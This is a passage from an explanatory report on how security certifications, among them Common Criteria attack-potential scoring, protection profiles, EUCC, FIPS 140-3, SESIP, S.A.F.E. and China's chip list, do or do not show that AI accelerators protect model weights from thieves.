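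If the attacker also needed a register manual available only under a non-disclosure agreement, the total would rise to 21 and the X1 would pass AVA_VAN.4. If only a few of the developer's engineers knew the necessary details, the total would be 29 and the X1 would pass AVA_VAN.5. Scoring the same flaw higher because the information is harder to get makes sense against an attacker who would struggle to get it, but it is less reassuring to someone worried about an intelligence agency that can recruit an engineer or break into the developer's network.

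The total can also fall without any change to the chip. If someone publishes a working version of the attack, a proficient person (3) could run it in an afternoon (0) with public information (0), brief access (1) and standard equipment (0). The total would then be 4, which is too low for any AVA_VAN level.

Evaluators also have to ask whether a partial success would lead to a useful attack. *CEM:2022* discusses an experiment that reveals a few bytes of a key, in which case evaluators must consider how the attacker would get the rest. A leak of a few bytes at a time may be useless for stealing a weight file that runs to terabytes, but it would be enough to steal the key that decrypts the file, which may be only 32 bytes long.

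### How smart-card evaluations score attacks

Smart-card laboratories use a version of the table designed for attackers who have the product in their hands. Evaluators score most factors twice, once for identification (finding the attack and making it work for the first time) and once for exploitation (repeating it on another card from written instructions), and add the two sets of points. The table replaces the window of opportunity with the number of samples the attacker needs, since attackers may destroy many cards while practising. It also gives points for "open samples", units on which an attacker can load test software or switch off protections.

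Because this version counts most factors twice, its totals cannot be compared with those of the general table. In the edition that European laboratories used before the EU's certification scheme, an attack had to score at least 31 for a card to pass AVA_VAN.5, compared with 25 in the general table. The EU scheme now prescribes its own version 2 of the smart-card document. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, covers larger equipment such as hardware security modules and treats the number of samples and the window of opportunity as separate factors.

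Scoring identification and exploitation separately would suit accelerators, because an attacker can spend months practising on a GPU at home and then need only a few minutes at the server that holds the weights. The general table combines both stages in one figure for time, so a buyer cannot tell from a high total whether the final theft would be quick enough to leave guards and monitoring software little time to react.

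### Which countries recognise which level

Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, as revised in 2014, member governments accept one another's certificates up to EAL2, with or without procedures for handling flaws. They also accept certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, which an international group writes and members endorse. These profiles can include requirements up to EAL4. If a German body certified the X1 at EAL4 without such a profile, other members would have to recognise the result only up to EAL2, which includes AVA_VAN.2. Private buyers can still read the whole certificate and decide how much of it to rely on.

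The American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership under the National Security Agency, does not award EALs. It accepts a product only if the security target conforms to an approved protection profile. It also requires "exact conformance", so the developer cannot add requirements that the profile does not allow. The profile prescribes specific tests for each function, which makes results from different laboratories easier to compare but gives evaluators less freedom to pursue unexpected ideas. The profiles also usually require only AVA_VAN.1. An American certificate may therefore reflect careful testing of individual functions but provide little assurance against a determined thief.

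The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established the EU's own Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC. EUCC certificates have one of two assurance levels, "substantial" for AVA_VAN.1 and 2 or "high" for AVA_VAN.3, 4 and 5. Confusingly, the methodology also uses "High" for the attack potential that a product must resist at AVA_VAN.5. An X1 with the 18-point flaw could pass AVA_VAN.3 and receive an EU certificate at level "high", even though it has only shown resistance to Enhanced-Basic attackers. If the maker puts the EUCC label on the product, the label must also give the AVA_VAN level, which is the more useful number to check.

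The EU scheme also normally limits AVA_VAN.4 and 5 to products in a technical domain for which it has agreed evaluation methods, or in a category covered by a protection profile it has adopted for these levels. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462*, which amended the scheme in December 2025, lists two such domains, "smart cards and similar devices" and "hardware devices with security boxes". Its list of adopted profiles for other products is blank.

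AI accelerators do not clearly fit into either domain. A small security processor inside the chip might count as a "similar device", but its certificate would not cover the GPU's memory or compute engines. To certify the whole accelerator, the certification body would have to argue that the case is exceptional and propose an evaluation method to the national authority, which can approve or change it. The restriction is sensible, since laboratories without an agreed method could score the same attack differently, but it leaves accelerator makers with no routine way to obtain the European certificate that would be most useful against capable thieves.

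### Legal effect of an EUCC certificate

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU, and most of its duties apply from December 2027. Under Article 27, a product with an EUCC certificate is presumed to meet the requirements that the certificate covers. A certificate covering only the X1's memory isolation would therefore not show that its maker handles reported vulnerabilities properly.

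The Act also lets the European Commission name certification schemes in a further legal act. A certificate at "substantial" or above from a named scheme replaces the outside assessment that a maker would otherwise need for the same requirements. The Commission can also require certification for products on the Act's list of critical products, which includes smart cards and security boxes but does not name AI accelerators.

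Article 42(2) of the AI Act creates a similar presumption for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring. A system certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, again only as far as the certificate covers them, and only if the scheme's reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies to the AI system, so a certificate for the accelerator it runs on would not be enough. Article 15 also covers attacks such as poisoned training data, which a chip evaluation would not normally address.

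Article 55 of the AI Act is more relevant to weights. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. The presumption in Article 42(2) does not cover this duty. A provider could use a certified accelerator as evidence of good security, but the certificate would not by itself establish compliance.

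### AVA_VAN.5 and state-backed attackers

The "High" attack potential in AVA_VAN.5 is below that of the state-backed attackers in RAND's SL4 and SL5. An expert (6 points) who works for more than six months (19 points) with public information, unlimited access and standard equipment reaches 25 points, which is already beyond High. A product can therefore pass AVA_VAN.5 even if the laboratory knows that this attack would succeed. The draft SL5 standard assumes a far larger and better-funded attacker than this.

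The table also captures very little about attackers of that size. It gives no points for money or for the number of people, and "experts in several fields" means different specialities, so a hundred firmware experts score the same as one. The score for elapsed time stops rising after six months. The highest total is 57, but all totals from 25 upwards get the same rating. An attack that takes one person seven months and a campaign that occupies a government agency for five years can therefore both count as beyond High.

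The laboratory also cannot score a technique that a state-backed attacker knows but no evaluator has thought of, even if it would take little effort to use. The methodology discusses an attacker's motivation, but the table gives it no points. A chip would therefore get the same score whether or not it held valuable weights, although such weights may attract far more effort than a typical certified product.

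AVA_VAN.5 is still worth having against such attackers. It rules out the easier attacks that the evaluators could find, and it may force an intelligence agency to spend more or to target an employee instead of the chip. The owner of the weights would learn more about the remaining risk from the laboratory's list of residual vulnerabilities, which includes any attacks that scored 25 or more, but would usually need the developer's permission to see it.

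## Protection profiles that cover parts of the problem

The developer of the X1 alone chose the boundary, the threats and the assumptions. A developer who claims conformance to a protection profile has to adopt the profile's. Under "strict" conformance the developer may add further requirements, but the "exact" conformance used in the American scheme allows only additions that the profile lists as options.

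Five published profiles cover some of the hardware and software around model weights. They were written for servers, phones, hypervisors and security chips. An accelerator maker can use some of them, but usually only for one part of the product or against attackers who are not after the weights.

### Servers that contain a GPU

The profile with the widest boundary is the *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (version 2.0, April 2026) from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). It applies to servers, desktop computers, laptops and tablets. The target of evaluation is the machine's hardware and firmware, and NIAP names GPUs among the typical components. On a server, the target also includes the management controller, a small computer on the motherboard through which administrators control the machine. Operating systems and hypervisors, which NIAP calls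 tenant software, are outside the target. If a manufacturer built the X1 into a server and claimed this profile, the chip, its memory and its firmware could be inside the boundary, but the X1's driver would be outside because it runs in the virtual machine.

Many of the mandatory requirements protect firmware. Each machine needs a root of trust, and NIAP tells developers to describe any additional ones separately, such as one for firmware that runs from an add-in card, as GPU firmware may. Any other firmware that can change must pass an integrity check. To test this, the evaluator alters some firmware and confirms that the machine reacts at the next start, for instance by stopping or restoring a good copy. The evaluator also makes at least three attempts to overwrite firmware without the official update mechanism. If altering the firmware would take too much time or money, the laboratory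 may rely on the developer's test results, provided the certification body agrees.

The machine must also prevent misuse of its debugging functions after delivery. The evaluator connects probes to the debugging ports, runs every documented read command and checks that the output contains no user data, security data or firmware. This test would be useful for a GPU, since an attacker who can switch on debugging may be able to read weights from its memory.

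The developer can choose between several mechanisms for firmware updates. One checks the signature before installation and protects against rollback, so the machine would refuse to install the old firmware 0.9 that the X1 itself would start. Another only requires someone to show that they are physically at the machine. That may suit a company that owns its servers, but in a rented data centre the people at the machine work for the operator.

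The profile offers much less on isolation. NIAP assumes that administrators are trustworthy and states that the machine is "not expected to be capable of defending against a malicious administrator". NIAP uses "administrator" to mean someone who manages the physical machine, and counts someone who runs the hypervisor as an ordinary user. It lists attacks by tenant software on the firmware as a threat, but puts direct attacks by one tenant on another out of scope. The mandatory requirements don't include hiding a virtual machine's memory from the hypervisor.

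The NIAP profile lists one threat between tenants, in which an attacker deduces another tenant's secrets from physical effects of the machine's operation. The only requirement it maps to this threat is a firmware update mechanism, on the grounds that updates can fix such leaks. In principle, a server could therefore conform while leaking secrets, as long as its maker can distribute a fix.

The profile covers enclaves only in an optional requirement, FDP_TEE_EXT.1. The enclave has to follow a standard from the Open Mobile Terminal Platform, a forum that mobile network operators created to discuss standards with phone makers. This is an odd choice, because NIAP excludes mobile devices from the profile. Evaluators check that the security target describes the enclave's protections and that the manual explains how to use it, but NIAP prescribes no tests. If a server's certificate includes FDP_TEE_EXT.1,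 the owner of the weights knows that the server has an enclave and that the server's maker has described it, but still has little evidence that the enclave would keep out the hypervisor.

NIAP's two use cases for servers differ mainly in physical protection:

- Use case 1 is a server in a physically secure data centre. NIAP adds requirements for logging and for authenticating administrators, and relies on the building for physical protection.
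- Use case 2 is a server that the building may not protect, or whose owner has stricter policies. NIAP adds the same requirements as in use case 1, together with FPT_PHP.2 and FPT_PHP.3, so the server must detect tampering, notify someone and respond automatically.

A weight owner who worries about technicians would therefore look for use case 2. The evaluator opens the case and tries each kind of tampering that the developer listed, so the owner still has to check that list. The developer also decides whom the server notifies, and a warning to the cloud operator's administrator is of little use to a customer who suspects the operator.

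The description of physical attackers is broad. It includes probing, side channels and fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs a chip to cause an error they can exploit. The assurance requirements are much weaker, because they stop at AVA_VAN.1. NIAP expects most of the known vulnerabilities in such machines to require more sophistication than a Basic attacker has, and does not expect laboratories to test for them until it has given every laboratory suitable tools. Its example of an attack that a laboratory need not try is one that requires expert skills and an electron microscope. The 18-point register attack on the X1 would not stop a server from passing either.

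NIAP also plans to require servers to verify critical components, which generally include graphics processors (GPUs), before using them, for example against a list signed by the manufacturer. This would make it harder to swap a genuine GPU for an altered one. NIAP classes the requirement as "objective", which means that it is optional for now but will become mandatory.

### Enclaves in phones

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips and devices, has a protection profile for trusted execution environments, now at version 1.3. It wrote the profile for phones and similar consumer devices, where one processor runs both an ordinary operating system such as Android and a small isolated system that handles payment keys, fingerprints or decryption keys for rented films.

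GlobalPlatform assumes that malicious software may have completely taken over the ordinary operating system, and requires the isolated system to protect its code, data and keys even then. Confidential computing treats a host in a similar way. The main functional requirements cover isolation while programs run, protected storage, a verified start and a unique identity for each enclave.

The assurance level is EAL2 plus AVA_TEE.2, a component that GlobalPlatform wrote. AVA_TEE.2 raises the assumed strength of the attacker from Basic to roughly Enhanced-Basic, without requiring all the source code and design documents that AVA_VAN.3 would. Like the smart-card method, it scores finding an attack separately from repeating it. This makes sense for phones, because an expert may need months and a laboratory to find a flaw that thousands of people can then exploit with a downloaded program.

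The profile covers physical attacks only to a limited extent, because it assumes that an attacker who holds the phone has modest skill and equipment when repeating the attack. A data centre technician could be more dangerous, because the weights on one server may be worth far more than a phone's contents and the technician can return to the server repeatedly.

An accelerator maker would struggle to claim conformance to this profile in any case. The phone's enclave is on the same chip as the system it is isolated from, so GlobalPlatform had no reason to write requirements for links between chips. Model weights have to travel over such links from a processor to a separate accelerator, and often on to several others.

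### Hypervisors as protectors and as attackers

NIAP's *Protection Profile for Virtualization* (version 2.0, May 2026) covers the hypervisors that cloud operators use to keep their customers apart. The target of evaluation includes the hypervisor, its management tools and the virtual machines that support it. It excludes the hardware, its firmware and any operating system underneath, and NIAP warns that a successful evaluation implies nothing about them.

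The central requirement is that virtual machines may exchange data only through mechanisms that an administrator can switch on and off, and the hypervisor must prohibit sharing by default. The hypervisor must also clear memory before giving it to another virtual machine, but the evaluator checks this only by reading the developer's account of how it is done. For disks, the evaluator runs a test by filling more than half of a drive with data, releasing the space and checking that a new virtual disk contains only zeros.

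Some of the requirements apply to GPUs. An administrator must be able to decide which virtual machine gets which physical device, and the evaluator tests this by granting access to a device and then withholding it. If a virtual machine has direct access to a device, as it usually does to a GPU in confidential mode, the hypervisor must use the hardware's isolation mechanisms to restrict that access. NIAP prescribes no tests for those mechanisms. The requirement to clear memory concerns memory that the guest operating system uses for its own programs, so it probably doesn't cover weights that a previous customer left on the GPU.

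All of these requirements protect customers from one another, but they cannot protect customers from the hypervisor, because the hypervisor enforces them. NIAP describes the hypervisor as the software that mediates access to all processor and memory resources. Customers have to trust both the hypervisor and the people who run it, whereas confidential computing treats both as possible attackers.

Suppose a cloud operator runs a certified hypervisor, and a developer loads model weights into an ordinary virtual machine on it. A dishonest administrator saves a copy of the machine's memory and extracts the weights. The hypervisor has still worked as certified, because NIAP assumes that administrators follow their guidance. If the developer uses a confidential virtual machine instead, the processor encrypts its memory and the administrator's copy is useless. The certificate contributes nothing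 to this protection, because the processor is outside the target of evaluation and NIAP assumes that nobody compromised the platform before the hypervisor was installed.

NIAP lists misconfiguration by "a malicious or inattentive administrator" as a threat. But the only requirement it matches to this threat prohibits sharing by default, and an administrator can switch sharing on. The requirement would therefore protect against careless administrators more often than malicious ones.

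The conflict is clearest in introspection, another of NIAP's objective requirements. Introspection lets a privileged part of the system look inside virtual machines for signs of an attack. This helps customers who trust their operator, but a confidential virtual machine is designed to prevent anyone outside from looking in. If NIAP makes introspection mandatory, operators may have to offer it for ordinary virtual machines and block it for confidential ones.

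NIAP also assumes that the surroundings provide physical security in proportion to the value of the system and its data. This is a demanding assumption for the weights of a leading AI model, and the data centre has to meet it without help from the certified product.

A certified hypervisor is still useful to a weight owner. Another customer on the same machine may have to break the hypervisor before attacking the enclave, and the evaluation gives some assurance that breaking it is difficult. The evaluation also covers attempts by one virtual machine to starve the others of resources, which memory encryption does not prevent.

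Developers can't fix the mismatch by adding requirements for confidential virtual machines, because both of NIAP's profiles require exact conformance. Common Criteria also has modules, which are documents that extend a profile to a particular kind of product, but NIAP allows none with either profile and removed those for virtualization in version 2.0. NIAP would have to revise one of the profiles or write a new one.

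### Security chips inside larger products

Two profiles suit an accelerator's small security processor better than they suit the whole product.

DSC-iTC's *collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2025) comes from an international technical community whose contributors include Google, Samsung, two testing laboratories and the American and British schemes. The community designed it so that a maker can have a component evaluated once and reuse the evidence in every device that contains an identical one. Under NIAP's server profile, a developer may leave the component out of the server's evaluation if a laboratory has evaluated it against the collaborative profile or is doing so at the same time.

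The component must store keys safely, control access to them, destroy them when necessary and control its debugging modes. It must also resist physical attacks and remain in a secure state when someone injects faults. Requirements on firmware authentication and rollback apply to some components, depending on the developer's choices elsewhere in the security target. The "root of trust for reporting", which lets a component make trustworthy statements about its state, is optional. A security processor could therefore conform without offering the function most important for remote attestation.

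DSC-iTC requires only AVA_VAN.1, however, so the laboratory judges the component's resistance to physical attack against a Basic attacker.

BSI-CC-PP-0084 is much more demanding. European chip makers wrote it for the chips in bank cards and passports, and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified it in 2014. BSI-CC-PP-0084 assumes that the attacker owns the chip and has a laboratory. The attacker may probe the circuits, alter them, measure the chip's power consumption, disturb it with voltage or light, or try to misuse functions left over from factory testing. The profile requires EAL4 with AVA_VAN.5.

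Both profiles include FPT_PHP.3, resistance to physical attack, but one requires AVA_VAN.1 and the other AVA_VAN.5. Someone who compared only the functional requirements might think the profiles gave similar protection.

PP-0084 also requires the laboratory to examine the security of the chip's design and manufacturing sites. The laboratory would therefore check much of what the X1's buyer has to take on trust about the factory.

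Such a certificate would be valuable for the part of an accelerator that holds the attestation key, since a thief with that key might obtain the weights without touching the accelerator that runs them. The certificate would not cover the GPU's main memory. Evaluating a whole GPU in the same way would be unrealistic, because a GPU is far larger and more complex than a card chip, and its software changes much more often.

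### The profiles compared with what weights need

The table compares the five profiles on eight functions that protect weights in use. "Own data" means the requirement covers only data inside the security chip.

| Function | Phone enclave (GlobalPlatform) | Server (NIAP) | Hypervisor (NIAP) | Security component (DSC-iTC) | Security chip (PP-0084) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation from the host's administrator | From the main operating system | Optional enclave, no tests | No, administrator trusted | Own data | Own data |
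| Encrypted memory | Isolation required, encryption not | No | No, but cleared before reuse | Own data kept confidential | Own data kept confidential |
| Attestation | Unique identity | Firmware checks, but no signed report for customers | Measured start planned | Optional | Optional proof of identity |
| Encrypted link to the accelerator | No | No | No | Only for the component's own channels, in some cases | Only for loading software, optional |
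| Links between accelerators | No | No | No | No | No |
| Key release | Key storage only | Optional key storage | No | Key storage only | No |
| Signed updates | Firmware checked at start | Yes, unless updates are local or impossible | Yes, for the hypervisor | In some cases | Optional |
| Tamper resistance | Limited | Use case 2 | No, left to the surroundings | Yes, against Basic attackers | Yes, against High attackers |

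The largest gaps are around the accelerator. None of the profiles requires protection for the links between accelerators. NIAP's server profile places both the GPU and the processor inside the target, so the bus between them is internal, and the profile does not require data on it to be encrypted. The H100 and the X1 both encrypt this traffic, but a laboratory following the profile would have no reason to test it.

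None of the five profiles covers the decision to release the decryption key. Several require safe storage for keys, but the key service that makes this decision normally runs on another machine. A developer with certificates under all five would have good evidence about the security chip and the firmware, some about the separation of customers, and very little about the memory that holds the weights.

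### How a new profile comes about

Certification bodies from several countries usually begin a collaborative profile by agreeing on a short statement of what the product should protect and from whom. An international technical community of makers, laboratories, certification bodies and sometimes users then turns this statement into threats, requirements and tests, and publishes drafts for comment. The Common Criteria Development Board, a committee of member countries, oversees the process, and each country decides whether to endorse the result.

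DSC-iTC published version 1.0 of its profile in September 2020. Version 2.0, which addressed comments from the Development Board, followed four years later, in October 2024. In November 2025, version 2.1 added post-quantum cryptography (methods meant to resist quantum computers) and changes that NIAP had asked for.

NIAP can also write a profile for its own scheme, with advice from a technical community. It began the server profile in November 2020 and published the first version in February 2022. Version 2.0 followed more than four years later. Companies and trade associations can also write profiles and submit them to a certification body, as happened with PP-0084. A laboratory then examines the profile much as it would a security target.

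A profile for accelerators would have to settle the questions that the X1's developer answered alone: whether the driver and the memory are inside the boundary, and whether the operator's technicians count as attackers. Makers would sit in the group that decides, and they have an obvious interest in leaving out attacks that their current products cannot resist. NIAP's objective requirements suggest a compromise. The profile could include resistance to probing from the beginning, leave it voluntary for one generation of chips and make it mandatory for the next.

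They would also have to choose an AVA_VAN level. A level well above AVA_VAN.1 would require laboratories that know how to attack accelerators and an agreed way of scoring what they find. The European Commission would have to adopt the profile before it could be used routinely at AVA_VAN.4 or 5 in the EU.

### What a developer can do without a suitable profile

In schemes that don't require a profile, such as Germany's, a developer can write a security target from scratch, as the X1's developer did. This is the most direct way to get memory isolation and the encrypted link evaluated, because the developer can name the hypervisor as an attacker and choose requirements to match. However, the certificate has limited recognition abroad, the American scheme rejects it, and buyers would find it harder to compare with a rival's.

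The developer can make comparison easier by borrowing from existing profiles without claiming conformance to them. NIAP's tests of debugging ports and its rules on firmware rollback would carry over to the X1 almost unchanged. The developer could also use GlobalPlatform's method to score discovering an attack separately from repeating it.

A developer could also claim a profile for only one part of the product. The X1's security processor might be evaluated under PP-0084, which requires strict conformance, so the developer could add a requirement for signed attestation reports. A second security target could then cover the rest of the accelerator at a lower assurance level. This would put the most expensive testing where a single stolen key does the most damage. The sales material would have to make clear that AVA_VAN.5 applies only to the security processor.

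A company that sells mainly to the American government may have to use the server profile unchanged. It can still give owners of weights other evidence about isolation, such as a private laboratory's report or access to source code. The owners would have to judge that evidence themselves, because no certification body would have reviewed it.

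## Cryptographic validation, lighter schemes and China's chip list

An accelerator maker that sells to the US government may need another certificate. US law requires federal agencies to protect sensitive data with cryptography validated under the FIPS 140 standard, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, an announcement by Corsec, a consultancy that guides companies through certification. The current version is FIPS 140-3, and NVIDIA obtained a validation for the H100 in July 2026 with Corsec's help.

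FIPS 140-3 covers only whether a product encrypts and signs data correctly and manages its keys properly. It does not officially confirm that the H100 protects model weights, though a buyer could easily think it does.

### How a FIPS 140-3 validation works

NIST and the Canadian government run the validation programme together. The vendor defines a boundary around the hardware, firmware and software that make up its "cryptographic module". An accredited laboratory tests what is inside the boundary, and NIST reviews the laboratory's report.

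The vendor can draw this boundary about as freely as a developer can define a target of evaluation, but has much less freedom in everything else. The standard fixes the requirements for each of its four levels, so the vendor cannot write a security target that leaves out attackers the module might not withstand. The requirements cover eleven areas, including physical security, key management and self-tests. The module receives a level in each applicable area, and its overall level is the lowest of these.

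Laboratories testing to FIPS 140-3 work through a published list of tests. The standard has no equivalent of AVA_VAN, so testers do not have to search the design for new attacks and score them. This makes two Level 2 modules easier to compare than two EAL4 products, but a flaw can survive if no test covers it.

The levels differ most visibly in what they demand of the casing and of the people who operate the module.

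| Level | Physical security | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | No authentication needed |
| 2 | Opaque coating or casing that shows signs of tampering | Authentication by role |
| 3 | Hard coating or strong casing whose removal would probably wreck the module; opening a cover erases the keys | Authentication of each individual |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, with immediate erasure of keys; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | Authentication by more than one factor |

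A Level 2 casing would not stop the technician from opening the X1's package. It would show marks afterwards, which helps a company that inspects its own hardware but not a customer who rents the accelerator and never sees it. At Level 3, the technician would probably break the module while opening it.

NIST also tests the algorithms separately. Its server sends inputs to the vendor's implementation and compares the results with the correct answers. This would expose an encryption engine that produces incorrect results, but not a driver that sends weights across the bus without using the engine.

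The vendor must publish a security policy, which is the most useful document for a buyer. It describes the module's boundary, exact versions, services and keys, and the rules for operating it. The laboratory's own report stays confidential. AMD (2023) is the security policy of a coprocessor inside some of AMD's laptop processors. In it, the laboratory atsec explains that it formatted documentation that AMD supplied, without altering the technical statements, and that AMD then edited the result. A security policy is thus largely the vendor's description of its own product, which a laboratory has tested and NIST has reviewed.

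Modules can spend most of this process waiting. Sec-certs' *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE* records that a module from Amazon's cloud business spent 377 days in NIST's queue, including 329 days waiting for a reviewer. The first review took 25 days, and the laboratory and NIST took another 23 to settle comments.

Before a module enters that queue, it appears on a list of products that laboratories are testing. Vendors sometimes cite this listing as progress towards a certificate, but NIST's *IUT List* (2026) warns that the programme has no detailed information about a module at this stage. The H100 was already on the list in 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*.

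### What NVIDIA's certificate covers

NIST's register of validated modules lists Nvidia Corporation's "H100 Tensor Core GPU" as a hardware module under certificate #5446, dated 28 July 2026. Corsec gives its security level as 2. Of the more than 200 modules NIST validated between late June and mid-November 2026, the H100 is the only one whose name identifies it as a GPU.

The register entry and Corsec's announcement leave out the boundary, the firmware version and the services, so a buyer has to look for them in the security policy attached to the certificate. The boundary matters most because "H100 Tensor Core GPU" could mean the whole circuit board, the package that contains the processor and its memory, or a few security circuits within the chip. FIPS 140-3 allows even the smallest of these, and the same register includes a "Controller Sub Chip Security Subsystem" from the memory maker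 Micron and a "Crypto Sub-Chip" from KIOXIA.

The name and level therefore do not show whether the memory that holds the weights is inside the boundary. The memory is inside if the boundary encloses the whole package, and outside if it encloses only the processor die or the encryption engines.

Even the widest boundary would not guarantee that the weights stay secret. FIPS 140-3 protects sensitive security parameters, chiefly keys, passwords and the values from which a module derives them. It treats model weights as ordinary data. The standard controls the interfaces through which such data enters and leaves a module, but it does not require the module to hide decrypted data from the machine's hypervisor. The firewall around the H100's protected memory could have a gap without violating any FIPS requirement, as long as the keys stayed safe.

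Corsec's announcement makes this easy to miss because it mentions the H100's "built-in NVIDIA confidential computing" a few lines after congratulating NVIDIA on the certificate. That phrase describes the whole product, and Corsec does not claim that NIST validated the confidential mode.

The certificate may still be useful evidence of how the weights are protected on their way to the GPU. The H100 decrypts them with an AES-GCM engine as they arrive over the bus. If the security policy lists that engine and its keys, the owner has good evidence that the algorithm works and that the module stores and erases the keys properly. This evidence covers only the GPU's end of the connection. The driver encrypts the weights at the other end, inside the confidential virtual machine, and it is almost certainly outside the validated module, because NIST lists the module as hardware rather than as a hybrid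 with software. An agency that needs validated cryptography along the whole route would have to check the driver's encryption software separately.

Level 2 also sets a minimum for physical protection. A hardware module must be rated on physical security, and its overall level is the lowest of its individual ratings, so tampering with the H100 must at least leave signs. Devices built to store keys often meet a higher level. Thales TCT (2026), an American maker of such devices, announced a Level 3 validation for its Luna T-Series one day after the H100's validation. A model's owner might keep the decryption key in such a device and release the key to a GPU. The physical requirements for the GPU are weaker, and the standard is not designed to protect the decrypted weights.

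A certificate also lists caveats and an expiry date. NIST's *Certificate #5394*, for an unrelated software module, is valid only "when operated in approved mode". If the H100's certificate carries the same condition, an owner would want to know whether the approved mode is compatible with the confidential mode. The software module was validated in the same month as the H100 and its validation expires in July 2031, so the H100's certificate probably also lasts five years.

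While it is active, the certificate covers only the validated version of the module. NIST (2026) lets vendors label a product as compliant as long as it "continues to use the validated version" of the module. A firmware update can therefore mean an H100 is no longer covered, and NVIDIA's newer GPUs need their own certificates. NVIDIA has at least one more module under review, a security module for its Vera server processor. NIST received the report on it in August 2026 and began its review in September, according to sec-certs' *NVIDIA Vera PSC Cryptographic Module*.

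### AMD's security coprocessor

A validated module may do very little, as AMD's laptop coprocessor shows. AMD put only four components inside the boundary: a bootloader, some fixed start-up code and the circuits for two algorithms. It excluded a processor, the memory management unit and the internal data paths on the same chip, mainly on the grounds that they do not perform or interfere with the cryptography.

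The module's only service is to check the signature on a database of keys when the machine starts. After a successful check, it removes itself from memory. The validation is at Level 1, and AMD marks the area for "non-invasive" attacks, such as measuring a chip's power consumption, as not applicable.

Checking a signature also requires little secrecy. Ruiloba Portilla (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* that a chip that verifies firmware at start-up only has to stop anyone from overwriting a public key. For remote attestation, it also has to keep a private key secret. AMD's validation is therefore no evidence that the chip could keep such a key from a determined attacker.

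AMD received two more certificates on 13 November 2026, for coprocessors named after its "Phoenix2" and "Granite Ridge" designs. Those designs are laptop and desktop processors, whereas data centres run AMD's confidential virtual machines on its EPYC server processors. AMD's Versal family of programmable chips is also on the list of products under test. Some Versal chips include circuits for AI calculations, but they are very different from the accelerators that run the largest models.

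The H100's validation is one level higher than that of AMD's laptop coprocessor, and it may cover the keys that protect weights on the bus. A buyer can judge how far this favours NVIDIA by comparing the tables of services in the two policies. If the H100's policy listed only signature checks at start-up, it would be little more relevant to model weights than AMD's.

### SESIP, PSA Certified and S.A.F.E.

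Parts of the industry have set up lighter alternatives to Common Criteria and FIPS 140-3 because both are slow and expensive. Two come from the field of small connected devices and one from data centres.

SESIP, the Security Evaluation Standard for IoT Platforms, is a simplified form of Common Criteria that GlobalPlatform publishes and that European standards bodies have adopted as EN 17927. The developer chooses from a short catalogue of security functions, such as isolation from hostile software, proof of a device's identity and state, secure updates and resistance to physical attack. At the lowest of the five levels, the developer assesses its own product and an outside party checks the result. At SESIP2 a laboratory tries to break the product without its source code, and at SESIP3 the laboratory has the code. The top two levels are about as demanding as AVA_VAN.4 and AVA_VAN.5. An evaluation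 at the lower levels can take weeks, while Common Criteria evaluations often take many months.

PSA Certified, which the chip designer Arm and several laboratories launched in 2019, focuses on a chip's root of trust. Level 1 is a questionnaire that a laboratory reviews. At Level 2, the laboratory spends about a month attacking the root of trust, mostly through software. Level 3 adds physical attacks such as power measurement and fault injection.

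A fixed time limit keeps the cost predictable, but it also limits what the testers can find. The 18-point register attack on the X1 took an expert between one and two months. A laboratory with the source code might find the attack faster, or it might run out of time. It would also be examining the root of trust rather than the engine that leaks the weights.

Makers have used both schemes mainly for microcontrollers, security chips and the software that runs on them, and neither is an established way to certify data-centre accelerators. SESIP's catalogue would still suit the X1 fairly well, because a developer could claim isolation, attestation and physical resistance without waiting for a protection profile. However, the X1 would be an unusually large product for such an evaluation.

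The Open Compute Project, an industry group in which data-centre operators and their suppliers share hardware designs, started its Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme (S.A.F.E.) in 2023 to review the firmware of data-centre devices. The device maker hires one of several approved security firms to check the source code for vulnerabilities. The firm then signs a short public report that identifies the firmware by its cryptographic fingerprint. The length of a review depends on how much code there is and how much of it has changed since an earlier review.

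The fingerprint makes these reports unusually useful to an owner of weights. The owner's verifier could compare it with the fingerprint in the GPU's attestation report and withhold the decryption key from any accelerator whose exact firmware no outside firm has reviewed. Owners can also easily check the public reports to see whether a particular accelerator and firmware version have been through the programme. They should check both, because the fingerprint from a review of last year's firmware would not match an updated version.

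S.A.F.E. has no certification body that checks the reviewer's work, and a firmware review does not show that the circuits behave as the firmware requires. A review could catch firmware that misconfigured the X1's memory firewall, but a mistake in the firewall's wiring would be much harder to see from the code.

### China's list of AI chips

China has gone further than any of these schemes in one respect, because its government assesses AI chips as a category of their own. On 26 May 2026 two state-backed bodies published the first "secure and reliable" results for AI training and inference chips. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center leads the programme, and its partner in the assessment was the National Secrecy Science and Technology Evaluation Center. Nine chips from seven makers passed:

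| Maker | Chips |
|---|---|
| HiSilicon (Huawei) | Ascend 310, Ascend 910 |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | Zhenwu M530, Zhenwu M890 |
| Biren | Biren 166 |
| Hygon | DCU-3G |
| Iluvatar CoreX | KCC-V100X |
| MetaX | MXC600 |
| Moore Threads | PH100 |

All nine chips received Level I, and the evaluators had not announced a higher level for any AI chip, according to DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026). The results are valid for three years from publication.

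The programme already covered ordinary processors, operating systems and databases. According to the official statement, as summarised in MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026), evaluators judge both the product and its developer on criteria that include core technologies, security safeguards and long-term sustainability. The assessment covers the product's life cycle, from design and manufacture to supply and maintenance.

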